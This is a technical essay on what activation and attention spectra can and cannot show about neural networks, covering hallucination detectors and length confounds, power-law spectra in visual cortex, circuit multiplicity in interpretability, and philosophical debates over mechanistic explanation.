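Some spectral detectors use attention instead of activations. An attention head moves information between tokens in a transformer. It produces a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. The singular values of this matrix describe the pattern of attention between tokens in one text, whereas the activation spectrum describes how a layer's units vary over many inputs or tokens.

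*Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) proves that many attention detectors cannot determine which way information flows. Dividing each column of the attention matrix by the square root of the total attention its token receives gives a matrix M. Transposing M exchanges the tokens that read with the tokens they read from, but it leaves the singular values unchanged, because the singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ gives Mᵀ = VSUᵀ.

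In a two-token example, one matrix has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1, so the second token reads from the first. Its transpose reverses the direction. Both matrices have singular values of 1 and 0 and the same symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, so a detector that uses only the singular values or the eigenvalues of the symmetric part cannot distinguish them.

The proof covers every measure that gives the same value for M and Mᵀ, but how much this matters depends on the model. In a language model that generates text from left to right, a token cannot attend to later tokens. Transposing the attention matrix would break this rule unless each token attends only to itself, so an analyst can already tell which direction is correct. The ambiguity matters more for models such as BERT, in which tokens attend in both directions.

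The paper is inconsistent about whether the theorem applies to EigenTrack. Its introduction and one corollary list EigenTrack among the blind methods, but the discussion after the corollary correctly says that the theorem does not limit methods based on hidden states. A covariance matrix equals its own transpose, so transposing it cannot reverse anything. A later passage also classes EigenScore as blind, and the same objection applies. Activation spectra still lose information about direction, because the covariance at a single time omits how activity at one step depends on earlier activity.

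### Three ways for length to enter a score

Dahlem and colleagues also examined how length affects detectors, and they describe three routes.

Answer length can affect detectors that use the spectrum of hidden states. LLM-Check averages the logarithms of eigenvalues much as EigenScore does, but over the tokens of one answer. Its score includes a term log(n − 1) for an answer of n tokens, so an answer of 101 tokens scores about 2.3 higher than one of 11 tokens with the same variances. The Marchenko–Pastur law in EigenTrack also depends on the number of tokens, through the ratio of dimensions to tokens. EigenTrack's fixed window should limit this effect once the window is full, but its recurrent network still receives more steps for a longer answer.

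Attention provides the second route. If each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the token in position i places 1/i of its attention on itself. The average of these shares falls from 0.29 in a text of 10 tokens to 0.05 in one of 100. The shares are the diagonal entries of the attention matrix, so a detector that uses those entries would register a difference between the two texts even though the rule for distributing attention is the same.

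The third route is through the probabilities of the output tokens and does not involve a spectrum. The average uncertainty per token is fairly stable, but a longer answer has more chances to contain one very uncertain token, so the maximum uncertainty tends to rise with length.

To control for length, Dahlem and colleagues grouped answers of similar length. Within each group, they removed any remaining linear relation between score and length and calculated AUROC. They then took a weighted average across the groups. Without these controls, AUROC was up to 0.28 higher.

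Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.96 on Dahlem and colleagues' sample from HaluEval, higher than any of EigenTrack's reported results on HaluEval (0.82 to 0.94). These results are not directly comparable, because Dahlem and colleagues used the answers supplied with the dataset, while Ettori and colleagues had models write new ones. But without a length baseline on the new answers, we cannot tell how much of EigenTrack's performance depends on length.

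Dahlem and colleagues tested a version of EigenTrack with a linear classifier in place of the recurrent one. It scored 0.63 for GPT-2 and 0.62 for BERT on HaluEval, and was near chance for most models on two other datasets. Because the models were small and the classifier was simpler, these results are weak evidence of how well the original EigenTrack works.

### A signal that changes sign

The main measure in the study by Dahlem and colleagues is conductance. To calculate it, we divide the tokens, in their roles as readers and as sources, into two sets. We then take the attention that crosses between the sets as a fraction of the total attached to the smaller set. Conductance is the lowest such fraction over all possible divisions. A low value means that attention has a bottleneck, and a high value means that it spreads widely. The second singular value σ₂ of the rescaled attention matrix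 is closely related to conductance φ through the Cheeger inequality:

φ²/2 ≤ 1 − σ₂ ≤ 2φ

If σ₂ is close to 1, conductance must therefore be low.

On HaluEval, hallucinated answers tended to have low conductance. On average, 47.5 per cent of them fell in the lowest third of all answers, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On MedHallu, a dataset of medical questions, 45.1 per cent fell in the highest third. A detector that learned from HaluEval to treat low conductance as a warning would tend to rank MedHallu's answers in the wrong order, and reversing a detector's ranking turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2.

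Dahlem and colleagues attribute the reversal to different failures in the two datasets, with the model's attention concentrated on too few tokens in HaluEval and spread too thinly in MedHallu. They present the reversal as a prediction of their theory, but a theory that treats both extremes as possible failures is compatible with either sign on any dataset. A harder test would be to predict in advance, from something other than conductance, which datasets should show which sign.

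Here too, length could explain the reversal, because longer answers were more often hallucinated in HaluEval (a correlation of 0.70) but less often in MedHallu (−0.21). The reversal persisted under length control, which suggests that length is not the whole explanation. But the control is weakest on HaluEval, where nearly all short answers are true and nearly all long ones false, leaving few answers to compare at equal length. When each dataset was divided into groups by length, the direction of the conductance signal was consistent across groups in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

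### What survives the controls

Some of the signal remained after controlling for length. The AUROC for length fell to about 0.50, as it must under this procedure, while the attention measures kept AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84. The strongest measure was the variation of σ₂ from layer to layer, for the small language model Pythia-160M on HaluEval. Dahlem and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.79 on the same dataset in newer models of up to 8 billion parameters.

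These values are somewhat inflated because the study used the labels to decide, for each measure, whether high or low values should count as a warning. A measure unrelated to hallucination would therefore score 0.5 or slightly more. The study also fed the models existing answers, so the results may not hold when models generate their own.

They then compared the real attention matrices with random ones that preserve how much attention each token receives. The random matrices serve the same purpose as Gaussian surrogates do for activations. Measured relative to them, σ₂ still had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.80, but conductance fell to between 0.51 and 0.57. Conductance thus mostly reflected how much attention each token received, while σ₂ also contained information about which tokens attended to which. The comparison does not show what this attention pattern does in the model, or whether changing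 it would prevent the error.

Hidden-state scores also remained somewhat informative. After length control, LLM-Check's scores were the best or joint best in 7 of the 11 combinations where the method applied, at 0.62 to 0.72. Dahlem and colleagues point out that such scores do not distinguish misdirected attention from missing knowledge, because both can change hidden states in similar ways.

### Performance on a common benchmark

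Detectors are hard to compare when each study uses its own models, prompts and labels. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one procedure, with full results for four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. All detectors received the same generated answers, and GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels. The detectors included EigenScore but not EigenTrack.

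The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models. Lexical similarity compares the words of several sampled answers, and perplexity measures how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on hidden states with labelled examples.

| Detector | Question answering | Summarisation | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.59–0.64 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.66–0.82 |
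| Lexical similarity | 0.60–0.71 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.69–0.82 |
| Perplexity | 0.67–0.76 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.63–0.78 |
| SAPLMA | 0.74–0.81 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.75–0.83 |

EigenScore was close to chance on summaries and much better on mathematics. Lexical similarity is the most informative comparison because it used the same five sampled answers as EigenScore. It scored higher for every model on all three kinds of task, though often by less than 0.03. It compares the answers' words rather than the spectrum of their activations, so it needs no access to the model's internal state.

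SAPLMA's results show that the hidden states contain more information about errors than EigenScore extracts. SAPLMA uses labelled examples to learn which directions matter, while EigenScore uses only eigenvalues and no labels. The two methods also use different sets of answers, so the gap between them does not isolate the value of directions.

No AUROC value in the benchmark's main results is below 0.5, which is surprising for so many weak detectors. The direction of each score may have been chosen to fit the data, which would make the weakest values slightly too high. The main results also do not control for response length, so EigenScore's success on mathematics could reflect either disagreement about the solution or the longer working that hard problems require.

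### When a warning is enough

A detector can be useful without explaining the errors it predicts. If long answers are more often false, a system can send them to a human checker, whether length causes the errors or the errors cause the length. Ettori and colleagues propose stopping a doubtful answer early to save computation, which also requires only a reliable prediction. For these practical uses, removing the effect of length may make a detector worse, even though it answers a scientific question.

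The spectrum is worth using in practice only if it adds information to signals that take less computation. EigenScore needs several answers to each question, while the length of a single answer takes almost no computation to measure. A useful comparison would train one classifier on answer length and another on length plus the spectral score, then test both on new questions. An improvement from adding the score would justify the extra computation even if nobody knew what caused it.

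The prediction must also hold where people use the detector, and the reversal between HaluEval and MedHallu shows that it may not. Dahlem and colleagues recommend using 50 to 100 labelled examples from each new setting to fix the sign and the threshold, but this calibration could fail unnoticed if the questions change. Knowing what the detector responds to would help predict when. For example, a detector that depends on answer length should stop working if users start asking for answers of a fixed length, whereas one that responds to disagreement about the facts might keep working.

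## What a spectrum can establish, and what evidence narrows the candidates

A warning system can use the spectrum if it correlates reliably with the problem being monitored, but the spectrum can also rule out mechanisms. If a layer's activations vary in only a few directions, the layer can supply only a few independent linear signals, which rules out any mechanism that needs more.

### The rank bound

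A linear readout is a weighted sum of a layer's units plus a constant, w·h + c. Its variance over a set of inputs is wᵀCw, where C is the covariance matrix of h. If Cw = 0, this variance is zero, so the readout gives the same value for every input in the set.

Suppose C has rank r, meaning r of its d eigenvalues are above zero. The weight vectors that satisfy Cw = 0 form a (d − r)-dimensional space. Adding one of them to a readout's weights changes the readout by at most a constant, so only the remaining r dimensions affect how the readout varies. The layer therefore supports at most r linearly independent non-constant readouts, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant.

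The earlier layer that responded to red and blue circles and squares had the spectrum (4, 1), so its rank is 2. Separate linear readouts give colour and shape. A third property, true only of red circles and blue squares, is the exclusive-or of colour and shape, and no weighted sum of the two equals it. The rank alone therefore excludes any mechanism in which the next step reads all three properties linearly from this layer.

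The bound does not limit how much information a layer contains. A single unit with the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 for the four images has rank 1, but a nonlinear function of that unit can recover colour, shape or their exclusive-or. The bound also does not limit the number of classes a network can distinguish. For example, a two-unit layer can place the twelve hours of a clock evenly around a circle, and the network can score each hour by the dot product of the layer's activations with that hour's point. The correct hour then always gets the highest score, although the twelve scores span only two dimensions.

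The bound also applies only to the inputs used to compute the covariance matrix. A layer's activations may vary in two directions over pictures of dogs but in fifty over pictures in general.

### Why effective rank gives no such limit

A four-unit layer with eigenvalues 97, 1, 1 and 1 has a participation ratio of 1.06 and an effective rank of 1.18, but it still supports four independent readouts. To get a signal of variance 1 from a direction with variance λ, a readout needs weights of length 1/√λ. If every unit has independent noise of variance s², the noise variance in that signal is s²/λ. A direction therefore becomes useless when λ is small enough compared with s², and the spectrum does not show how small that is. The language model that kept its accuracy after losing its ten leading directions was evidently using directions with lower variance.

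A high value is more informative than a low one, because neither measure can exceed the rank. The spectrum 12, 6, 4, 3 has a participation ratio of 3.05, which excludes any mechanism that confines the activity to three directions.

These statements concern the true spectrum, but a measured spectrum can make the dimensionality look too low or too high. A hundred independent units of variance 1 have a participation ratio of 100, but a sample of 50 inputs gives a value of only about 33. Noise can raise the measured dimensionality. Suppose a signal varies in one direction with variance 10, and each of 100 units adds independent noise of variance 0.1. One eigenvalue is then 10.1 and the other 99 are 0.1, so the rank is 100 and the participation ratio is 3.9, while both would be 1 for the signal alone. An apparent collapse in dimensionality is therefore convincing only if the comparison uses the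 same number of inputs and a similar level of noise.

### The power law in visual cortex

The best-known attempt to draw a theoretical conclusion from a spectrum comes from neuroscience. In 2019, researchers reported recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice viewing about 2,800 natural images. The nth eigenvalue was roughly proportional to 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. The scaling persisted when the researchers whitened the images, so it did not simply come from the images' own power law.

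The researchers argued that an exponent much below 1 would make the code too sensitive to small changes in the image. A simplified version of the argument treats the response along each principal direction as a wave across the space of stimuli. A wave of frequency k and variance λ has an average squared slope proportional to k²λ, and a smooth response requires these squared slopes to add up to a finite total. If the stimuli have d dimensions, the number of waves with frequency up to k grows as k^d, so the wave of rank n has a frequency of about n^(1/d). With λₙ ∝ n^(−α), it contributes about

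n^(2/d) × n^(−α)

to the total, which is finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d. The limit is 3 for stimuli with one dimension and 2 for stimuli with two. Natural images have so many dimensions that it is only slightly above 1.

Like the rank bound, this result can rule out candidates. It excludes smooth codes whose eigenvalues fall too slowly, but it concerns an infinite sequence of eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of a finite population always have a finite sum, so applying the limit to a recording means assuming that the measured trend would continue.

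The researchers proposed that an exponent near 1 makes the code as efficient as smoothness allows, since a flatter spectrum uses more dimensions. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, questioned the measurement behind this proposal. The original method ranked directions by their total variance, signal plus noise, and then estimated the signal variance along each. Suppose one direction has a signal variance of 4 and no noise, and a second has a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 6. Their total variances are 4 and 7, so the method ranks the second direction first and returns the signal spectrum as (1, 4) instead of (4, 1).

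In simulations matched to the mouse data, the original method underestimated the exponent. Pospisil and Pillow instead computed unbiased estimates of the averages of successive powers of the signal eigenvalues, then looked for a spectrum with those averages. For the original seven recordings, this method gave a broken power law, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten eigenvalues and about 1.2 for the rest. An exponent of 1.2 is still compatible with a smooth code, but it is no longer at the smoothness limit, so that limit does not explain the exponent.

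The revised spectrum is higher- or lower-dimensional than a 1/n law depending on the measure used. Its participation ratio was on average 1.68 times as high, yet 357 directions captured 75 per cent of the variance, compared with 902 under the 1/n law. Its first ten directions hold about 30 per cent of the variance, as they would under an exact 1/n law for 10,000 neurons. The revised spectrum, a broken power law, divides that share more evenly among the ten, which raises the participation ratio, and then falls faster. The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), emphasises the faster fall and calls the representation "substantially lower-dimensional".

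### Several theories for one exponent

Even if the exponent were exactly 1, smoothness would not be the only possible explanation. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, prove that a large population can represent stimuli accurately even when its response is not smooth. They derive the same power law from a trade-off between the energy the neurons use and the efficiency of the code. Pospisil and Pillow suggest that noise alone might account for the broken power law, because the most efficient code flattens the spectrum when the input has little noise and steepens it when the input has a lot.

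The spectrum is more useful as evidence against a theory that predicts a different shape. *AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes*, a conference poster from University College London, reports power-law spectra in mouse V1 for striped patterns at finely spaced angles. Standard models give each neuron a smooth, bell-shaped response curve around a preferred angle, and they predict a much faster decay. If all the curves have the same width σ and the preferred angles are evenly spread, the eigenvalue for a wave of frequency k is proportional to exp(−k²σ²). For σ = 0.5 radians, this factor is 0.78 at k = 1, 0.018 at k = 4 and about one ten-millionth at k = 8.

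The data therefore rule out a population of identical smooth curves, but not smooth curves in general. If the curves' widths vary evenly, down to very narrow ones, and their peaks have equal heights, their contributions add up to eigenvalues that fall roughly as a power law, 1/k³, even though every neuron's curve is smooth.

### The same exponent in other brains and networks

*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also reports an exponent close to 1 in monkeys, but from only 166 neurons, which may be too few for a stable estimate. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) used brain scans of people who each viewed about 10,000 images. The spectrum was consistent with a power law over almost four orders of magnitude of rank, with an exponent of about 1.6 in the person they describe. They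 warn that the exponent depends on the estimator, so it is not comparable with the mouse figure.

They also point out that two people could have similar spectra but "use different latent dimensions to encode images in distinct ways". To check, they learned a rotation that aligned one person's responses with another's on some of the images, then measured the covariance between the two people's responses along each aligned direction on other images. Many directions were shared. This evidence for a common code comes from comparing the two people's responses image by image, and their separate spectra do not contain the information needed for that comparison.

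A comparison with the frontal cortex shows why this second step was necessary. Responses there were about ten times weaker and much less consistent between people, but their spectrum fell off in a similar way, so a similar slope can occur in a region that does not specialise in vision. Conversely, *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* found that some higher visual areas lack a power-law spectrum, so the pattern may not hold throughout the visual system.

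Artificial networks do not consistently favour the exponent reported for the mouse. Gerum and colleagues' small networks did best with exponents of 2 to 3. Their convolutional networks, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, were most accurate with exponents below 1 but most resistant to deliberately altered images with exponents around 3. The researchers suggest that brains may need more dimensions because they perform many tasks, whereas each network performed only one. If the best exponent depends on the task, a match between a network's exponent and a brain's is weak evidence that they work alike, and a mismatch may reflect different tasks rather than different mechanisms.

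### Why prediction needs more than eigenvalues

A spectrum also cannot determine how well a layer predicts a particular target, such as a label or the response of a neuron. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, show what is missing for ridge regression, which fits a linear readout while penalising large weights. With p training inputs, the expected error as a share of the target's total squared size is

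E(p) = Σ WᵢEᵢ(p), where Eᵢ(p) = κ² / [(1 − γ)(pλᵢ + κ)²]

The λᵢ are the activation eigenvalues, up to scale. The matching eigenvector of the similarity table XXᵀ has one entry per input, and Wᵢ is the share of the target's squared size that lies along it. κ and γ depend on the eigenvalues, the penalty and p, but not on the target. The eigenvalues therefore determine how quickly the readout learns each direction, and the Wᵢ determine how much each direction matters for the target.

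The layer with eigenvalues 4 and 1 gives a short example. Take p = 1,000 and a penalty that makes κ = 1,000, for which γ is below 0.001 and we can ignore it. The error factors are

(1,000 / 5,000)² = 0.04 and (1,000 / 2,000)² = 0.25

Colour lies entirely along the first direction, so its error is 4 per cent, while the error for shape is 25 per cent. Swapping the activations for the red square and the blue circle also swaps these two errors but leaves the spectrum unchanged. The exclusive-or of colour and shape lies along neither direction. Its eigenvalue is zero and its error factor is 1, as the rank bound requires.

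Canatar and colleagues tested the formula by predicting neural responses in four areas of monkey visual cortex from 516 layers of 32 vision networks. It accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in measured error for two higher areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), and about 90 per cent for V1 and V2.

They then combined the eigenvalues from an early or late layer of each network with the alignments from either layer. For V1, early-layer eigenvalues gave lower errors, and the alignments made little difference. For IT, late-layer alignments gave lower errors. Eigenvalues can therefore be the deciding factor, but finding out when they are requires measuring both eigenvalues and alignments. Training improved predictions of the brain mainly by improving alignment. This qualifies *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, which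 linked better prediction to effective dimensionality, a function of the eigenvalues alone. That link was strongest in high-level visual cortex and absent in monkey V1.

Even the error does not identify the geometry that produced it. Four directions that each contribute 0.1 give the same total error as one direction that contributes 0.4. Canatar and colleagues distinguish such cases by applying the participation-ratio formula to the error terms, which gives 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. Networks with similar errors often differed on this measure.

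### The exponent as a measure of quality

In *α-ReQ*, Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022) propose using the exponent α to judge, without labels, how well a network's activations will serve new tasks. They prove two results for linear readouts, assuming the spectrum follows a power law. With N training examples, the time gradient descent needs grows as N^α. For 1,000 examples, raising α from 1 to 2 increases that time from the order of a thousand steps to the order of a million. Their upper bound on the error for new data, however, is higher when α is low. They conclude that good activations should have an intermediate exponent, typically close to 1.

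Neither result accounts for how the activations align with the task. The eigenvalues 4 and 1 have an exponent of 2 for both the colour and shape tasks, although the errors in the ridge example differ by a factor of six. An upper bound that covers both tasks can be correct without showing which has the larger error. The proposal makes more sense for a broad range of tasks, because if the targets are spread evenly over the directions, every Wᵢ is equal on average and the average error depends only on the eigenvalues. Whether real tasks are spread this way is an empirical question.

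In their main experiment, Agrawal and colleagues compared layers of nine pretrained vision networks on images from outside the networks' training data. They report a correlation of −0.922 between the exponent α and accuracy for layers with α above 1, and the same value for layers with α below 1. The second figure may be a misprint, because an optimum near 1 would imply a positive correlation below it. Accuracy also rose with depth, and the deepest layers of all nine networks had exponents close to 1, so other changes with depth could produce much of the correlation. In the later comparison of 260 models by Arputharaj and colleagues, the exponent had almost no predictive value.

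The nine networks also included convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process images in very different ways, yet their deepest layers had similar exponents.

### What each further measurement adds

An investigator can narrow the candidates by adding measurements in roughly the order below, which reflects how much access each requires. A later measurement does not always contain the information in an earlier one.

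| Added evidence | Ambiguity it can remove | Ambiguity that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with a target | which information lies along which directions | whether the network uses it |
| Higher-order statistics | relations among three or more units, and often the directions of independent sources | which unit computes from which |
| Lagged or cross-layer covariance | which activity predicts later activity | unrecorded causes, and signals that always occur together |
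| Interventions on directions or components | whether the output depends on them | other components that could have the same effect |

The two networks that shared a layer with eigenvalues 4 and 1 have identical activations in that layer on every image, although one outputs colour and the other shape. Neither alignment nor any higher-order statistic of the layer can therefore distinguish them, whether an investigator uses the statistic in independent component analysis or compares it with surrogate data.

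The covariance between the layer and the output can distinguish the colour network from the shape network. Suppose the output is 1 or −1 for the four shapes and 0 for the blank image. The output's covariances with the two units are then 2 and 0 in the colour network, and 0 and 1 in the shape network.

If the investigator has only red circles and blue squares, this evidence can't distinguish the networks either. Colour and shape always vary together in these inputs, so both networks give the same outputs and all their covariances match. An intervention can still distinguish them. On a red circle, the activations are (2, 1). Changing the first activation to −2 and leaving the second at 1 reverses the colour network's output but not the shape network's.

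On these two kinds of image, the activations vary only along the direction (2, 1), the leading principal direction. Removing that direction sets both units to zero and silences both networks, so an experiment on principal directions would not distinguish them. The intervention that does distinguish them produces the activation (−2, 1), which never occurs among these images. In a large network, such an unusual activation can engage pathways that are normally inactive, so a change in the output may not reveal how the network works on ordinary inputs.

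### Many explanations that pass causal tests

Interventions do not guarantee a unique explanation, even when the investigator can test every component. Méloux and colleagues counted 85 error-free sub-networks in the small exclusive-or network described earlier, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also counted 159 perfect matches for just two candidate algorithms.

As the hidden layers widened from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Requiring an explanation to account for more behaviour may therefore help narrow the candidates, but it did not reduce them to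 one.

Some of this multiplicity may come from redundancy in the network. If a network contains two copies of a useful unit, a sub-network with either copy may produce the right answer and pass the test. The two sub-networks then count as incompatible explanations, although the full mechanism includes both copies. Méloux and colleagues point to stricter criteria under which an explanation must also justify leaving out the remaining components. These criteria would help with duplicates but would not settle cases in which two different algorithms match the same units.

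### Tests on pretrained language models

Exhaustive searches of this kind are impossible in a large model, but researchers can exhaustively search a small part of one. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected groups of 12 neurons (units in the feed-forward blocks) and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

The first experiment shows how an intervention can mislead. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero in a small Qwen3 model reduced its preference for the correct answer to questions about capital cities by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their activations on other capital questions also had almost no effect. These activations were nearly constant across questions. The model depended on the neurons, but the experiment gave no evidence that they contained information about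 a particular city.

The second experiment used questions that require two steps, such as naming the villain in the story whose hero is the main character of *The Lion King*. The correct answer is Scar and the intermediate one is Simba. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from the question about the main character into the two-step question. In three models with one to two billion parameters, this made the intermediate answer score higher than the correct one in 28 of 32 cases. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect. In 17 of the 28 cases, at least two non-overlapping subsets of neurons could each reverse the preference.

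Two separate subsets of neurons can each reverse an answer without being separate mechanisms. Suppose the correct answer leads by 3.5 points and each of eight neurons reduces the lead by 1. Any four can reverse it, so two groups of four with no neuron in common can each do so, even though all eight contribute to the same sum. With a lead of 7.5, all eight would be necessary. The measurements fit this account fairly well, because a scaled sum of single-neuron effects explained 84 to 90 per cent of the variance in the subsets' effects. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 points, but in 4 of 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz calls that comparison exploratory because it uses a cut-off chosen after seeing some of the results.

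The choice of method can also change which explanation researchers find. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) repeated the search for a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right name. Mahale varied seven aspects of the analysis, including how to disable a component and how to score the result, using only settings from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections.

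That figure partly reflects differences in size, as the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 connections that lies wholly inside one of 10,000 overlaps with it by only 0.1 per cent. But the conclusions drawn from the circuits also differed. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU AI Act, describing the circuit's size and most important layers. Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the second most common to late layers. Using the same scoring measure throughout reduced the disagreement only to 59 per cent.

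The circuits still contained some information about the model. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only which layers were most important, the disagreement fell to 27 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The study covers one small model and one task, so the rate could be quite different for other models or tasks.

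## Description or explanation: can a spectrum answer a why-question?

When many incompatible circuits pass the same tests, we can keep looking for the right one or ask whether we need to identify a circuit to answer the question. Some philosophers of neuroscience hold that a model explains only by describing a mechanism, so a spectrum can describe a network but not explain it. Others hold that some explanations succeed because they leave the mechanism out.

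### Explaining by describing the parts

Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, argues that a computational model explains a phenomenon to the extent that it describes the mechanism that produces it. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turn this into a test. A model passes only if its variables plausibly correspond to the mechanism's parts and their activities, and its equations to causal relations between those parts. A model that fails may still predict accurately, but it only redescribes the phenomenon. An incomplete model can pass, though Kaplan thinks a more detailed one explains better, other things being equal.

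One model that Kaplan and Craver discuss concerns hand movements. People who move both index fingers from side to side in parallel, and gradually speed up, suddenly switch to moving them in mirror image. The Haken–Kelso–Bunz model describes this with a single variable φ, which is 0 for mirror movement and 180 degrees for parallel movement:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Near 180 degrees, small deviations shrink if 4b is greater than a and grow if 4b is less than a. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers move faster, so parallel movement becomes unstable when the ratio reaches 1/4. The model captures this switch well. But a and b do not stand for any particular muscle, neuron or connection, so by the mapping test the model describes the switch without explaining it.

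On the mechanist view, an activation spectrum is something that a mechanism must account for, rather than an explanation itself. An eigenvalue need not correspond to any unit, and a power law relating the eigenvalues is not a causal relation between parts. The spectrum is still useful for testing proposed mechanisms, because a mechanism that produces the wrong spectrum must be wrong or incomplete.

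The explanation of a spectrum may also lie partly outside the network. Early recordings from several brain areas showed that a few components could account for most of the activity. Perich points out that this is probably to be expected when animals perform a narrow range of laboratory tasks. Activity in the motor cortex, for example, seems to have more dimensions across a broad set of movements than during simple reaching. A researcher who attributed the small number of components in the motor cortex to its wiring alone would have missed the effect of the task.

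### Explaining by showing what does not matter

Most animal species have roughly equal numbers of males and females, although they determine sex in very different ways. If a population of 100 males and 50 females produces 300 young, the average male has 3 offspring and the average female has 6, because every offspring has one father and one mother. Parents who produce more daughters will then have more grandchildren, and natural selection will push the ratio back towards equality. The argument assumes that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise and that mates come from the whole population. It holds whether chromosomes or the temperature of the nest determine an animal's sex.

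Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that some explanations are neither causal nor mechanical, and that their power does not come from features the model shares with real systems. On their account, a very simple model can explain the behaviour of many different systems if we can show why the details that distinguish those systems are irrelevant to that behaviour. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, applies this account to a mathematical model of neural activity and argues that the mechanist framework cannot accommodate the explanation the model provides.

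Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that if a simple model and a real fluid behave alike because they belong to the same class, the account cannot explain why the model explains the fluid but the fluid does not explain the model. Lange also argues that the account may amount to the view it opposes, that models explain through features they share with their targets.

A researcher who explains the failures of several networks by their shared spectrum is citing a common feature, so the explanation does not depend on Batterman and Rice's more controversial thesis. But the researcher still has to show that the differences between the networks are irrelevant to the failures.

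The theorem about random layers shows that most details of the nonlinear function do not affect the spectrum. This explains why layers with very different nonlinear functions have the same spectrum, but it does not show that the spectrum explains anything else about those layers.

### Efficient coding as an answer

Another argument against the mechanist view comes from neurons in the visual cortex that respond to bars at a preferred angle. If a second bar appears across the first at a different angle, the response falls, even though the neuron's direct input from the first bar has not changed. The normalisation model accounts for this by dividing each neuron's input by a constant plus the total input to that neuron and its neighbours. Suppose the constant is 1, and the preferred bar gives the neuron an input of 9 and its neighbours none. The response is 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9. If the second bar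 gives the neighbours a total input of 10, the response drops to 9/(1 + 9 + 10) = 0.45.

The same division describes neurons in the fruit fly's olfactory system, and different circuits can carry it out. One explanation for why such different circuits perform the same computation is that it makes the responses of different neurons less redundant and lets each neuron use more of its range. This efficient-coding explanation does not describe how any particular circuit performs the division.

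Some philosophers conclude that computational neuroscience has its own, non-mechanistic style of explanation. *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* rejects that conclusion. Part of the disagreement seems to be about which question a model should answer. The efficiency argument concerns what the division achieves, while a circuit diagram would show how a particular brain performs it, so neither replaces the other.

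One proposal of the same form is that the spectrum of the mouse visual cortex has an exponent near 1 because this is as efficient as smoothness allows. The proposal doesn't mention wiring, but it can still be tested, and it lost much of its support when Pospisil and Pillow revised the exponent.

The spectrum alone fully answers some questions. Suppose we want to compress a layer's activations to two numbers per input and then reconstruct them linearly. If the spectrum is 12, 6, 4, 3, we must lose at least 28 per cent of the variance, because the best two directions hold only 18 of the 25 units of variance. Every layer with this spectrum has the same limit, so learning more about the circuit would not improve the answer. A mechanist can fairly reply that this is a mathematical fact about the activations, and that we still need a mechanism to explain why they have those eigenvalues.

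An explanation that attributes a network's failure to its spectrum must meet a similar standard. Across the mechanisms in question, networks with the same spectrum should fail at about the same rate, and when the spectra differ, the failure rates should differ as the explanation predicts. Showing that many networks share a spectrum is not enough, because the colour and shape networks in our earlier example shared one but gave different answers.

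### Several ways to change one spectrum

The interventionist account of causation offers a way to test such claims. Under this account, one variable causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second while the second's other causes stay fixed. But an intervention on a summary can leave unspecified what happens to its components.

Total cholesterol is the standard example. Suppose a total of 180 units consists of 130 units of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and 50 units of HDL, which lowers it. Removing 20 units of either kind reduces the total to 160, but the risk falls if we remove LDL and rises if we remove HDL. Lowering total cholesterol therefore has no single effect on the risk. Causal inference researchers call such a manipulation ambiguous, and suggest that ambiguity may help explain why some experiments do not replicate and why observational studies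 sometimes disagree with experiments.

Eigenvalues have the same problem, because the spectrum does not specify which direction encodes the answer. Suppose a layer's first unit is 2 for red images and −2 for blue ones, and its second unit is 2 for circles and −2 for squares. If all four kinds of image are equally common, the spectrum is (4, 4). A readout that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to each unit's value, then uses the signs to name the colour and the shape, gets each right 97.7 per cent of the time.

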